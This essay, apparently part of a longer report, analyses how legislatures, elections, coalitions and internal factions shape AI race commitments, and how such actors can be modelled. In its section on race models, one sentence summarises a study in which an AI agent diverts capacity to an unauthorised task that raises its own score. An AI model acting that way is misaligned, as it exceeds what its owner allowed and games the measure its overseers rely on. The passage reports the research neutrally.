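Congress is a veto player for federal law, since a bill must pass the House and the Senate and normally needs the president's signature. Most bills also need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to reach a vote. These hurdles make laws hard to pass and hard to repeal or change. At the end of 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. Congress has also put AI provisions into its defence bills, which it reliably passes each year.

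For example, suppose the strictness of federal AI rules runs from 0 (none) to 1, and there is no law yet. The president wants 0.2, and the members of Congress whose votes decide the outcome want 0.7. The president prefers anything below 0.4 to having no law, so Congress can get a law of just under 0.4. Then a president arrives who wants 0. If Congress hasn't changed, the law stays where it is. If the new Congress wants 0.3, it will accept a cut to no lower than 0.2. If the rules had been in an executive order, the new president would have cut them to 0 without needing Congress.

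*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that might provide such a law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
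| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval first | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |
| Control over pace | Not directly addressed | Not directly addressed | CAISI can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a legal commitment to pace AI development. It could let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, the kind of research that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* feared. It is also the only one of the three with support from both parties, since Maloy, who supports it, is a Republican.

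But it is still a discussion draft. Although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as it became law, most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, two months before the next presidential election. A new president would inherit rules that very few people were used to or had a stake in keeping. To enact the bill, the Democrats who won Congress in November 2026 need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

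A president can weaken a law without repealing it. In 2024 Congress banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The ban took effect on 19 January 2025. The next day, Trump revoked Biden's AI order and told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok ban. He extended the delay for about a year, until a sale went through. A Commerce Department that disliked the SAFE AI Act could likewise set very loose limits on capabilities or never set any.

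Treaties do not reliably bind later presidents. A president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate to join a treaty, but presidents have often withdrawn without anyone's approval. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 on his own authority. Congress can restrict withdrawal, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a new law. A Chinese planner would probably find an American promise to slow down most convincing if it combined a treaty that had a similar restriction with a law requiring companies to comply, but such a promise would also be the hardest to get.

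### Britain's three prime ministers

Britain has fewer veto players than the United States. A prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can repeal almost any law, so British commitments would be more fragile if only legal form mattered.

Rishi Sunak hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023 and founded Britain's AI Safety Institute, but said he was in no rush to regulate. Keir Starmer's Labour government replaced Sunak's in July 2024. It kept the institute and promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but no bill followed. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, and days later it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

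The change of party altered British policy very little. The larger shift came seven months into Starmer's term and three weeks after Trump's inauguration, which suggests that pressure from Washington, or a wish to attract AI companies, mattered more than who was prime minister.

Andy Burnham, also from Labour, has since replaced Starmer. On 30 November 2026 he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the prime minister's office. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter reported that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. If the compact is another non-binding declaration, a later government could quietly drop it, as others did with Bletchley. The institute has continued through two changes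 of prime minister, and its American counterpart through a change of president.

### Whether turnover corrects mistakes

Some commitments are wrong, which is a reason to make them easy to cancel. Biden's diffusion rule limited chip sales to Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, which are unlikely to compete with America to build superintelligence, and a president who hadn't written the rule could drop it without embarrassment. Voters should also have a say. In 2024 they elected a candidate whose party had promised to repeal Biden's order, and they would have had no say over it if elections couldn't undo such commitments.

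A law with several veto players can also become too weak and stay that way. In the example with a law at 0.4, if an accident persuades Congress that 0.9 is right but the president still wants 0, the law does not change.

The American record only partly supports this argument. Ending the diffusion rule may well have corrected a mistake. Revoking the executive order probably did not, since 16 months later Trump was asking companies for something similar. Trump had revoked the order himself, so this reversal did not require an election. The revocation was also not a response to anything learned about AI, because the Republican Party had promised it in July 2024.

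A commitment can allow for correction and still set conditions on withdrawal. Bush had to give six months' notice before leaving the missile-defence treaty. In the example of two equal players, a successor with C = 1 gains from ending a mutual pause only while the rival keeps pausing. If notice gives the rival time to start racing too, the successor does better by keeping the pause. Six months might be enough, given Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

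Requiring notice would not stop a government from racing in secret, so inspections would matter as much as the wording. The example also leaves out any benefit from getting powerful AI sooner. A successor who cared mostly about that benefit might give notice on the first day, but the rival would at least know when to end its own pause.

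## Leaders who need to stay in power

A president deciding whether to keep an AI commitment also has to think about elections. Suppose a pause would eliminate jobs this year and prevent a disaster ten years from now. The country might gain a great deal from the pause, but the president who ordered it might lose office over it. This is a principal-agent problem with the country as the principal and its leader as the agent.

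### Time in office as a discount rate

A country usually outlasts its leader. Suppose it discounts future benefits at a yearly rate r, and its leader, who cares only about benefits enjoyed in office, has a yearly chance h of losing office. The chance of still being in office after t years is about e⁻ʰᵗ, so the leader gives year t a weight of

e⁻ʳᵗ × e⁻ʰᵗ = e⁻⁽ʳ⁺ʰ⁾ᵗ.

The leader therefore discounts at roughly r + h.

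Fudenberg and Koh find that heavier discounting favours racing if the risk of disaster grows as AI gets further ahead of safety research. The greatest dangers then come late in the race, and an impatient player gives them little weight. If the risk instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as AI passes the safety threshold, the discount rate has no effect, because racing has the same net advantage or disadvantage at every date.

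The example with an effective hazard of 0.9 uses a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. If that rate alone rises above about 6.5 per cent, the effective hazard falls below the lower cutoff of 0.5, and permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium. A leader whose rate of losing office, h, is slightly larger than the country's discount rate, r, would therefore race where the country might have paced. Many leaders meet that condition, because an even chance of losing office every four years gives an h of about 17 per cent a year, and governments usually discount the future at only a few per cent a year.

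However, the example describes a slow race, in which profits grow more slowly than r. A leader's short horizon matters less when the danger arrives sooner. The table shows how much weight different players give to a catastrophe when r is 5 per cent and h is 17 per cent.

| | Catastrophe in 2 years | Catastrophe in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| A leader who cares only about time in office | 0.64 | 0.01 |
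| A leader who cares half as much about the years afterwards | 0.77 | 0.19 |

A leader who fears a catastrophe equally whether it comes before or after they leave office discounts it at r, as the country does. Caring about a legacy also makes a leader more patient, but it doesn't necessarily favour pacing. A leader who wants to be remembered for beating China to superintelligence may care a lot about the distant future and still race.

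### Winning coalitions

A leader also has to please particular people. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues call them the winning coalition, the people whose support a leader needs in order to stay in power. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote the model of firms racing to AGI, is a different person.)

Suppose a leader can spend 1,000 either on rewards for the coalition of supporters they need to stay in power or on an AI safety programme worth 2 to every citizen. A coalition of 100 would prefer the rewards, which give each member 10, but a coalition of 1,000 would prefer the programme, because the rewards would give each member only 1. Leaders who need many supporters should therefore provide more public goods, which benefit everyone. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno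 de Mesquita and his colleagues add that supporters are more loyal when the leader could replace them from a large pool of people, which lets the leader do less for them.

Democracies will not necessarily be more careful with AI. Their citizens may regard beating a rival country as a public good, in which case a large coalition could favour racing.

The first statistical tests of the theory had a serious flaw. Coalition size and democracy are closely correlated, and to separate their effects, Bueno de Mesquita's team used a method that attributed everything the two had in common to coalition size. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, corrected this and found that 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or reversed. The original tests had associated the largest coalitions with nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, more than four times the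 corrected estimate.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits, so the effect is probably real, though smaller than the book claimed. The theory is harder to apply to China, because nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say how many people Xi Jinping needs to keep on his side. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of the theory, questions whether the idea of a winning coalition is useful in autocracies where formal rules don't determine who takes power.

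### Audience costs

The people who can remove a leader may also make the leader's threats more credible. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) studied leaders who make public threats and then back down. The political damage they suffer at home is called an audience cost. In Fearon's model, this cost rises as the confrontation goes on, so a leader who persists shows the rival that the threat is serious.

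A public promise to pause AI development might work the same way. In the earlier example of two equal players, a player with C = 1 gains about 0.07 by racing while its rival pauses. If the leader would lose more than that by breaking the promise, the leader keeps it as long as the rival also pauses.

Fearon thought democracies were better at showing resolve because voters can punish leaders who back down. The political scientist Jessica Weeks replied in 2008 that party elites can punish an autocrat too, if they can organise against him and foreigners can see that they might. Soviet officials removed Khrushchev in 1964 after the KGB, the secret police, agreed to cooperate. Weeks found that democracies were no better than most autocracies at showing resolve in military disputes. The exceptions included personalist regimes, in which one person controls the security services and senior appointments.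 If China has become such a regime under Xi, other countries have less reason to rely on his public promises.

There is little evidence that audience costs matter in real crises. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for them in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague, and the public cared more about the policy than about the leader's consistency. Audience costs might still matter without showing up in the record, because leaders who fear them will avoid empty threats. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) accounts for this by estimating audience costs from a model of how disputes escalate, and finds that press freedom and rivalries matter as well as regime type.

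AI commitments are often as vague as the threats that Snyder and Borghard describe. For example, voters would struggle to say exactly when anyone had broken Trump's September accord with six AI companies.

### Gambling for resurrection

A leader who is about to lose office may take risks that the country would refuse. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) argue that this happens because voters don't know whether a war was a good idea at the start, so they judge the leader by how it turns out. A leader who would lose office by ending an unsuccessful war may then keep fighting in the hope of victory, even though well-informed voters would stop.

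An AI race could tempt a leader in the same way. In the earlier example, a country with C = 4 gets 0.5 from a mutual pause and only 0.20 by racing alone. Suppose its leader has a 10 per cent chance of surviving the next election if the pause continues, but would certainly survive after a safe win. Racing against a paused rival brings a safe win with probability 0.82 × 0.85, or about 70 per cent, so a leader who cares only about staying in office will race.

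In practice, insecure leaders seem to be more cautious. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity*, studied 1,364 leaders between 1919 and 1992 and found that those at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. This is good evidence against the idea that leaders start conflicts to stay in office. It is weaker evidence against Downs and Rocke, who mainly explain why leaders continue wars that are going badly.

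How a leader expects to lose office may matter more than how likely the loss is. Chiozza and Goemans (2011) argue that conflict offers little to leaders who expect to leave through an election, but that leaders who fear a coup or a revolution have little to lose by it. If the same is true of AI competition, an American president who expected to lose an election would be less likely to take risks than an autocrat who feared prison.

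### American voters and campaign money

Trump can't run for president again, so the midterm elections of November 2026 threatened his party's control of Congress but not his job. The public was already uneasy about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

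The industry tried to influence the elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but can't give money to candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, favours lighter regulation, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

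A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. By June, groups affiliated with Public First had spent $16.6 million on congressional races (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)).

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on a single Democratic primary in New York, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored frontier-safety legislation. Bores lost, but in Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had attacked AI money and refused to drop an AI transparency bill under White House pressure, won his race for the state senate (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on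 the campaign trail*, 2026).

By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's sources thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the groups backed then lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

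It is hard to tell how much this money mattered. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so many Republicans would have lost whoever supported them. A group can also improve its record by backing favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI groups modelled themselves, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Transformer's post-election article, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

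Fear of the voters might still have influenced Trump, who asked companies in June to submit their models for testing and signed the accord six weeks before the vote. The timing also fits another explanation, that Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed the government in April. Nobody has measured whether the public opinion recorded in the surveys changed what Trump did.

### Selling the idea of a race with China

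Companies can also influence a leader by changing the leader's beliefs about the rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have used the idea of a race with China to ask for money and resist regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California safety bill would let China take the lead.

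The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found that lobbyists had already used the same argument against a data protection law and antitrust reforms, and that companies now also use it to seek subsidies. The argument doesn't always help them, because the same fear of China led to chip export controls, which cost Nvidia sales. Supporters of those controls, including Amodei and research groups funded by Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder, promoted the idea of a race too.

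This lobbying could speed up a race even if it changed nobody's goals. In the earlier example, a player with C = 4 does better by pausing if it thinks its rival is at least 31 per cent likely to pause. If lobbyists persuade a president that the chance is 20 per cent instead of 40, racing becomes the better choice. The rival may then race too. At a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that Trump's AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it harder to argue for safety measures in China.

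There is good evidence that companies made these arguments and that officials repeated them, but much less evidence that the arguments changed policy. In 2026 the industry was still warning that 50 different sets of state rules would give China an advantage (The Next Web, 2026). The Senate had heard that warning the year before and still refused to block state AI laws. Some officials also had their own reasons to worry about China.

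### Growth, self-reliance and the 2027 congress

Xi doesn't face voters, but he needs the party's support, and economic growth helps him keep it. The government aimed for around 5 per cent growth in 2025, and its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, fits this goal. According to Transformer, the plan focuses on spreading AI through existing industries and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

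A leader who cared only about staying in power might choose this policy, but so might one who cared only about the country. The same is true of technological self-reliance, which protects Xi from the embarrassment of an American cut-off and China from the economic damage. The ministries' rationing of Nvidia chips is therefore weak evidence of which motive matters more.

The Chinese Communist Party's next congress, in 2027, will choose the leadership for the next five years. Xi might avoid risks before then, or he might want a technological triumph to present to the delegates. Either motive could explain almost anything China did in 2026, including its reversals on H200 chips. Earlier congresses don't help decide between them, because the last one ended in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released.

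### Whether the type of government predicts AI policy

The theories make some predictions about AI, at least if safety counts as a public good. The record so far doesn't fit them very well.

| Theory | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Winning coalitions | Democracies do more to protect the public | China set binding rules for public chatbots in 2023, and the United States still has no comparable federal law |
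| Audience costs | Leaders who can be punished at home keep their public promises | Trump kept his party's promise to revoke Biden's order, and his own safety accord is too recent to judge |
| Gambling for resurrection | Leaders in political danger take more risks | Trump asked for more safety testing five months before his party lost Congress |

China's chatbot rules are a less clear exception than they seem, because they protect the party from criticism as well as the public from harm. Still, AI policy varies widely among democracies. The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024, while Britain has yet to introduce a bill. American policy changed direction in 2025 and again in 2026, and the type of government can't explain either change because it stayed the same.

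The studies of coalitions and insecure leaders compared many countries over decades. Only two countries lead in AI, and they also differ in wealth, access to chips and the size of their AI companies, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of democracy. Following one country as its leader's position changes would be more informative. If Trump's AI policy stays the same after the new Congress meets in January 2027, or Xi's does after the party congress, their need for political support probably didn't determine it.

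## Ways to model a player made of several decision-makers

A modeller who thinks ministries, voters or staff affect an AI race can add them to a model in several ways. The main methods need different information and suit different questions.

| Method | What the modeller supplies | What the method gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level game | The agreements each domestic group would accept | The agreements both sides can accept | Where the groups' views come from, and which acceptable agreement the negotiators pick |
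| Veto players | Who can block a change, what each of them wants, and the current policy | The changes nobody would block | People with influence but no veto |
| Legislative bargaining | Who votes, who may propose, and how costly delay is | Who gets what, and how soon | Pressure outside the formal rules |
| Agent-based simulation | A rule of behaviour for every member | How often each outcome occurs over many runs | Any guarantee that other plausible rules would give the same result |
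| Role-play | People, roles and a scenario | A few detailed stories | Probabilities, and the motives of the real office-holders |

### Two-level games

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as two games that a leader plays at once, one with foreign governments and one with the domestic groups whose approval the leader needs. A country's win-set is the set of agreements those groups would accept, and two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

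Suppose two countries are negotiating over how strictly to inspect each other's data centres, from 0 (no inspections) to 10 (inspectors always present). Country A has two ministries that must both agree. One accepts anything from 3 to 7 and the other anything from 5 to 9, so A accepts 5 to 7. Country B accepts 2 to 6, so the two countries can agree on anything from 5 to 6. If A's legislature must also approve the deal and accepts only 7 to 10, A can accept only 7. B rejects 7, so there is no deal, even though both ministries and B would have accepted anything from 5 to 6.

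Domestic limits can also help a negotiator. Suppose A's president wants strict inspections and B wants lax ones. If only the first ministry had to agree, deals from 3 to 6 would be possible, and negotiators who split the difference would settle on 4.5. The second ministry refuses anything below 5, so the range narrows to 5 to 6 and the midpoint rises to 5.5. The stubborn ministry helps the president much as a deliberately tough manager helps an owner. A legislature that accepted only 6 to 10 would help more, because the only possible deal would then be 6.

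The limit helps only if it rules out deals the president dislikes and leaves at least one that B can accept. Raising the legislature's minimum from 6 to 7 turns the president's best possible result into no deal. B must also believe the limit is real, and presidents have a reason to exaggerate how stubborn their legislatures are.

So far, a single player who accepts 5 to 7 would represent A just as well as two ministries do. Putnam's main example is harder to fit into a one-player model. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not get it adopted without foreign pressure. The German chancellor,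 Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant about a stimulus he privately favoured. American negotiators occasionally invited foreign officials to press them harder on oil imports.

Two unified states can also exchange concessions that neither would make for nothing, so the deal alone is not evidence of division. Schmidt's private views and the American invitations are better evidence, though Putnam admits it is hard to know what the governments would have done without the summit. Even insiders disagreed about what caused Japan's stimulus. An official at the finance ministry, which had opposed it, said "seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics", while one at the trade ministry guessed fifty-fifty.

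If Putnam is right, a foreign demand can change which side wins inside a government. American officials who wanted to limit the pace of AI development but kept losing the argument might welcome a Chinese demand that the US do so. A model with fixed national preferences cannot represent this change.

Putnam himself called the two-level game a metaphor. A modeller can use it to find the possible deals, but has to add a rule for choosing among them, such as splitting the difference.

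### Veto players

Veto player theory starts from the policy already in force. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) counted as veto players both institutions, such as a president or a legislative chamber, and the parties in a governing coalition. A veto player can be a group, which agrees when a majority of its members do. According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, the modeller needs to know how many veto players there are, what they want and how cohesive each group is.

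Suppose inspection strictness is now 4, and there are three veto players whose ideal levels are 5, 6 and 9. Each accepts any change that brings strictness closer to their ideal. The first will accept an increase to anything below 6, because 6 is as far from 5 as 4 is. The other two would accept larger increases, but they need the first player's consent. Strictness therefore rises to 5 if the first player makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and to almost 6 if either of the others does. According to Wikisum's notes on Tsebelis's later book, making the offer is worth more to a player near the centre of the group, and less when policy is hard to change.

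Once strictness is between 5 and 9, nobody can change it, because the player who wants 5 blocks any increase and the player who wants 9 blocks any cut. A fourth veto player who wanted 7 would make no difference, since the others already block every change that player would block. A modeller can therefore leave out any veto player whose preference lies between those of two others.

The method works best when law or custom makes clear who has a veto. OpenAI's employees had no veto in 2023, yet they reversed the board's decision. The Commerce Department had at most one vote in four on putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, but it controlled the drafting. A modeller could add either to the list of veto players afterwards, but could not have used the model to identify them beforehand.

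### Legislative bargaining

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models the rules for making proposals. In the simplest version, members divide a fixed sum by majority vote. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the others can only accept or reject it. If a majority rejects it, a proposer is again chosen at random, but the delay makes the sum worth less.

Imagine that an AI company's research, product and safety divisions share out 100 units of computing power this way, and that each delay costs a tenth of the value. Before anyone knows who will propose, each division expects a third of the total on average. A division that rejects an offer can therefore expect a third of 90, so it will accept 30 now. The proposer needs only one other vote. It offers 30 to one division and nothing to the other, and keeps 70. With n members, where a delay reduces the value of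 the sum to a fraction δ, the proposer keeps

1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

The safety division gets 70, 30 or nothing, depending on who makes the proposal and which partner they choose. Nobody's preferences change, but an outsider who saw the division's share fall from 70 to 0 might conclude that the company had stopped caring about safety.

The proposal rules also produce a definite answer where unrestricted majority voting would cycle, as it did among the three agencies choosing whether to race. That answer depends on assuming that members don't punish one another for earlier votes. Without this assumption, a group of five or more sufficiently patient members could end up with any division.

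Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) tested the model in a laboratory. Proposers took more than their partners, as the model predicts, and in groups that could not amend proposals, they increasingly paid only as many members as they needed to pass a proposal. The model's numerical predictions were less accurate.

The model suits decisions about budgets better than decisions about safety. Computing power that goes to one division is lost to the others, but everyone in the company benefits from avoiding a disaster, whichever division did the work. Chief executives can also overrule their divisions, so a vote is a poor description of how most companies decide.

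### Agent-based simulation

If a company has hundreds of relevant people, a modeller can write a program in which each follows a simple rule, then run it many times. This can show how a small change in one person's rule alters what the whole group does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this in 1978 with a riot, but the same reasoning applies to resignations. Suppose a company has 100 employees. One resigns whatever happens, another resigns once one colleague has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on, until all 100 have resigned. If the second employee instead waits for two resignations, only the first leaves.

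The average number of resignations that an employee waits for before quitting has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, so a model of the typical employee would treat the two companies as almost identical, although one loses everybody and the other loses one person. The method's main weakness is that the result depends on exactly how one employee would react, which nobody outside the company could measure.

### How few race models have factions

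No AI race model from 2025 or 2026 seems to include factions inside a company or country that bargain over its speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) divides the reasons for racing into impatience, the harm a disaster does to others, and the contest to be first, none of which is a disagreement inside a player.

Some recent models come close to representing factions that compete over how fast to develop AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) splits a firm into an owner, who decides how much work to hand over, and an AI agent, which can divert some of its capacity to an unauthorised task that raises its own score. This is a principal-agent problem without competing factions. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) simulates regulators, companies and users, each choosing between strategies, but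 its subject is misinformation.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modelling, criticises existing models for neglecting the social context of AI development. It raises the question of how users' trust and public scandals might change developers' incentives. Both influences come from outside a company, so even this agenda leaves out most of the company's internal politics.

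### Role-play

Role-play has gone further in giving the people inside an organisation separate parts. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, described a game that they had tried at more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants. In most of these, players chose their own roles and could attempt almost anything. By 2019 the designers had also developed a more structured version for eight players:

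- the presidents of the United States and China, each with a defence chief
- the chief executives of Alphabet and Tencent, each with the head of the company's AI laboratory

Players negotiated, then chose public and secret actions. Each organisation had limited AI talent to assign to projects, and dice rolls determined whether the projects succeeded. In almost every game, players kept pursuing more advanced technology even after earlier advances had proved dangerous. Some of the coalitions that held together crossed company lines. One of these, between the heads of the AI laboratories, somewhat resembles the coalition behind *Pacing the Frontier* several years later.

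The designers had played only a few games of the structured version when they wrote about it, and many players knew little about what a technology chief executive or the head of a laboratory wants. Their lack of knowledge matters a lot because the game is about how these decision-makers differ.

The game grew into Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Four teams, usually of two or three people, represented two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chose two policies and divided its research effort without knowing the other teams' choices.

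The American side was less unified than the Chinese side. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often. Every two turns, representing four years, a dice roll decided a presidential election, and a change from a Democrat to a Republican usually damaged trust and existing agreements. If the American government tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator could require another roll to represent opposition in Congress.

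Players representing China and its technology company, by contrast, often sat together and planned as a single actor without anyone telling them to. In the real world, Chinese agencies spent much of 2026 keeping out chips that Chinese companies wanted. Of the 35 games with a recorded location, 28 took place in Britain or the United States and none in China. The games are therefore better evidence of how mostly Western players imagine China than of how China behaves.

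The teams also found it hard to slow down. In the few games with an agreement to slow or share development, at least one team usually cheated. No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Anthropic's six-week training delay in 2026 suggests that real companies may be slightly more cautious, though that delay was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a final victory.

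These games can't show how likely any outcome is. The three facilitators designed the game, judged the players' actions and drew the lessons. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also built in some results, including regular American elections.

Role-play can reveal moves a modeller had not thought of. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in each role.

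### Language models as stand-ins

Experiments with simpler games give more comparable data. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

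The player who was ahead at the end won a prize but risked losing everything. The chance of losing everything was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had made unsafe choices half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

People made about as many unsafe choices when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test for this effect, and it needs confirming in a new experiment. Each person also played a whole company alone, so the experiment cannot show how a divided company would behave.

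In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models. They compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from people.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

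GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its choices followed a different pattern. The opponent's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive power in a statistical model of people's choices, but only 7 per cent in a model of GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

People also varied much more than most of the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play, though some records fit none of them. All eleven patterns appeared among the people, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. If a modeller used copies of one such model as a company's directors, they would probably agree with one another far more than real directors do.

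Giving each copy a different personality doesn't solve the problem. In one study, changing a model's instructions from the most cautious personality to the most risk-loving raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, but people's measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. A modeller who tells one copy to be a cautious safety researcher and another to be a bold investor has therefore decided much of their disagreement in advance.

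A model may also be wrong about how the game works. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move would change the state of the race. Stronger models would probably do better, but even a model that plays perfectly may not be a good stand-in for an organisation whose members make mistakes and want different things.

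For now, language models are more useful for finding gaps in a simulation's rules, or moves worth studying, than for predicting what a particular board or ministry will do. To justify predictions, a modeller would first have to show that the simulated organisation makes the same decisions as the real one in cases the modeller did not use to write the simulation's instructions.

### When to add another decision-maker

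Every extra decision-maker adds numbers that the modeller has to choose. In a race between two countries, each with its own estimate of C (the cost of uncontrolled AI), the modeller chooses two estimates. If each country has three factions, the modeller needs six estimates of C and also has to decide how much influence each faction has. A country's shares of influence add up to one, so choosing two of them fixes the third. That adds four numbers across the two countries, for a total of ten.

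Even the two original numbers can give a modeller too much freedom. In the earlier example of two equal players, a modeller who picks each side's C after seeing the result can fit a mutual race, a mutual pause or a race by either side alone, so the fit doesn't explain the result. With ten numbers, this is easier to do and harder for readers to notice. Roussel and colleagues warn that adding to their own model could make it harder to understand and less widely applicable.

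Alongside their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. With its standard settings, the model predicted unsafe choices 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent, and 2 per cent when it was 90 per cent. Real players behaved almost the same at both risk levels. The model reproduced this pattern once the researchers had greatly weakened the effect of success on which strategies spread and raised the rate of random changes in strategy. The better fit shows that the model can describe these players if it allows for enough noise in their behaviour, but testing whether it predicts other people's behaviour would require new data.

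A modeller should add a decision-maker only if doing so changes a prediction and if evidence other than the decision being predicted shows what that person or group wants and can do. The larger model should then be more accurate than the one-player model on decisions that the modeller did not use to build it.

In the inspection example, A's first ministry fails this test. It accepts 3 to 7, and the only possible deals, from 5 to 6, lie well inside that range, so the modeller can ignore the ministry unless its limits change a lot. The legislature passes the test if the law requires its approval and its earlier votes show that it will refuse anything below 7, because adding it to the model then changes the prediction from a deal to no deal.

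The designers of Intelligence Rising reached a similar conclusion by trial and error. They added teams to early games that could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it, and found that these teams rarely had a significant effect on the outcome.

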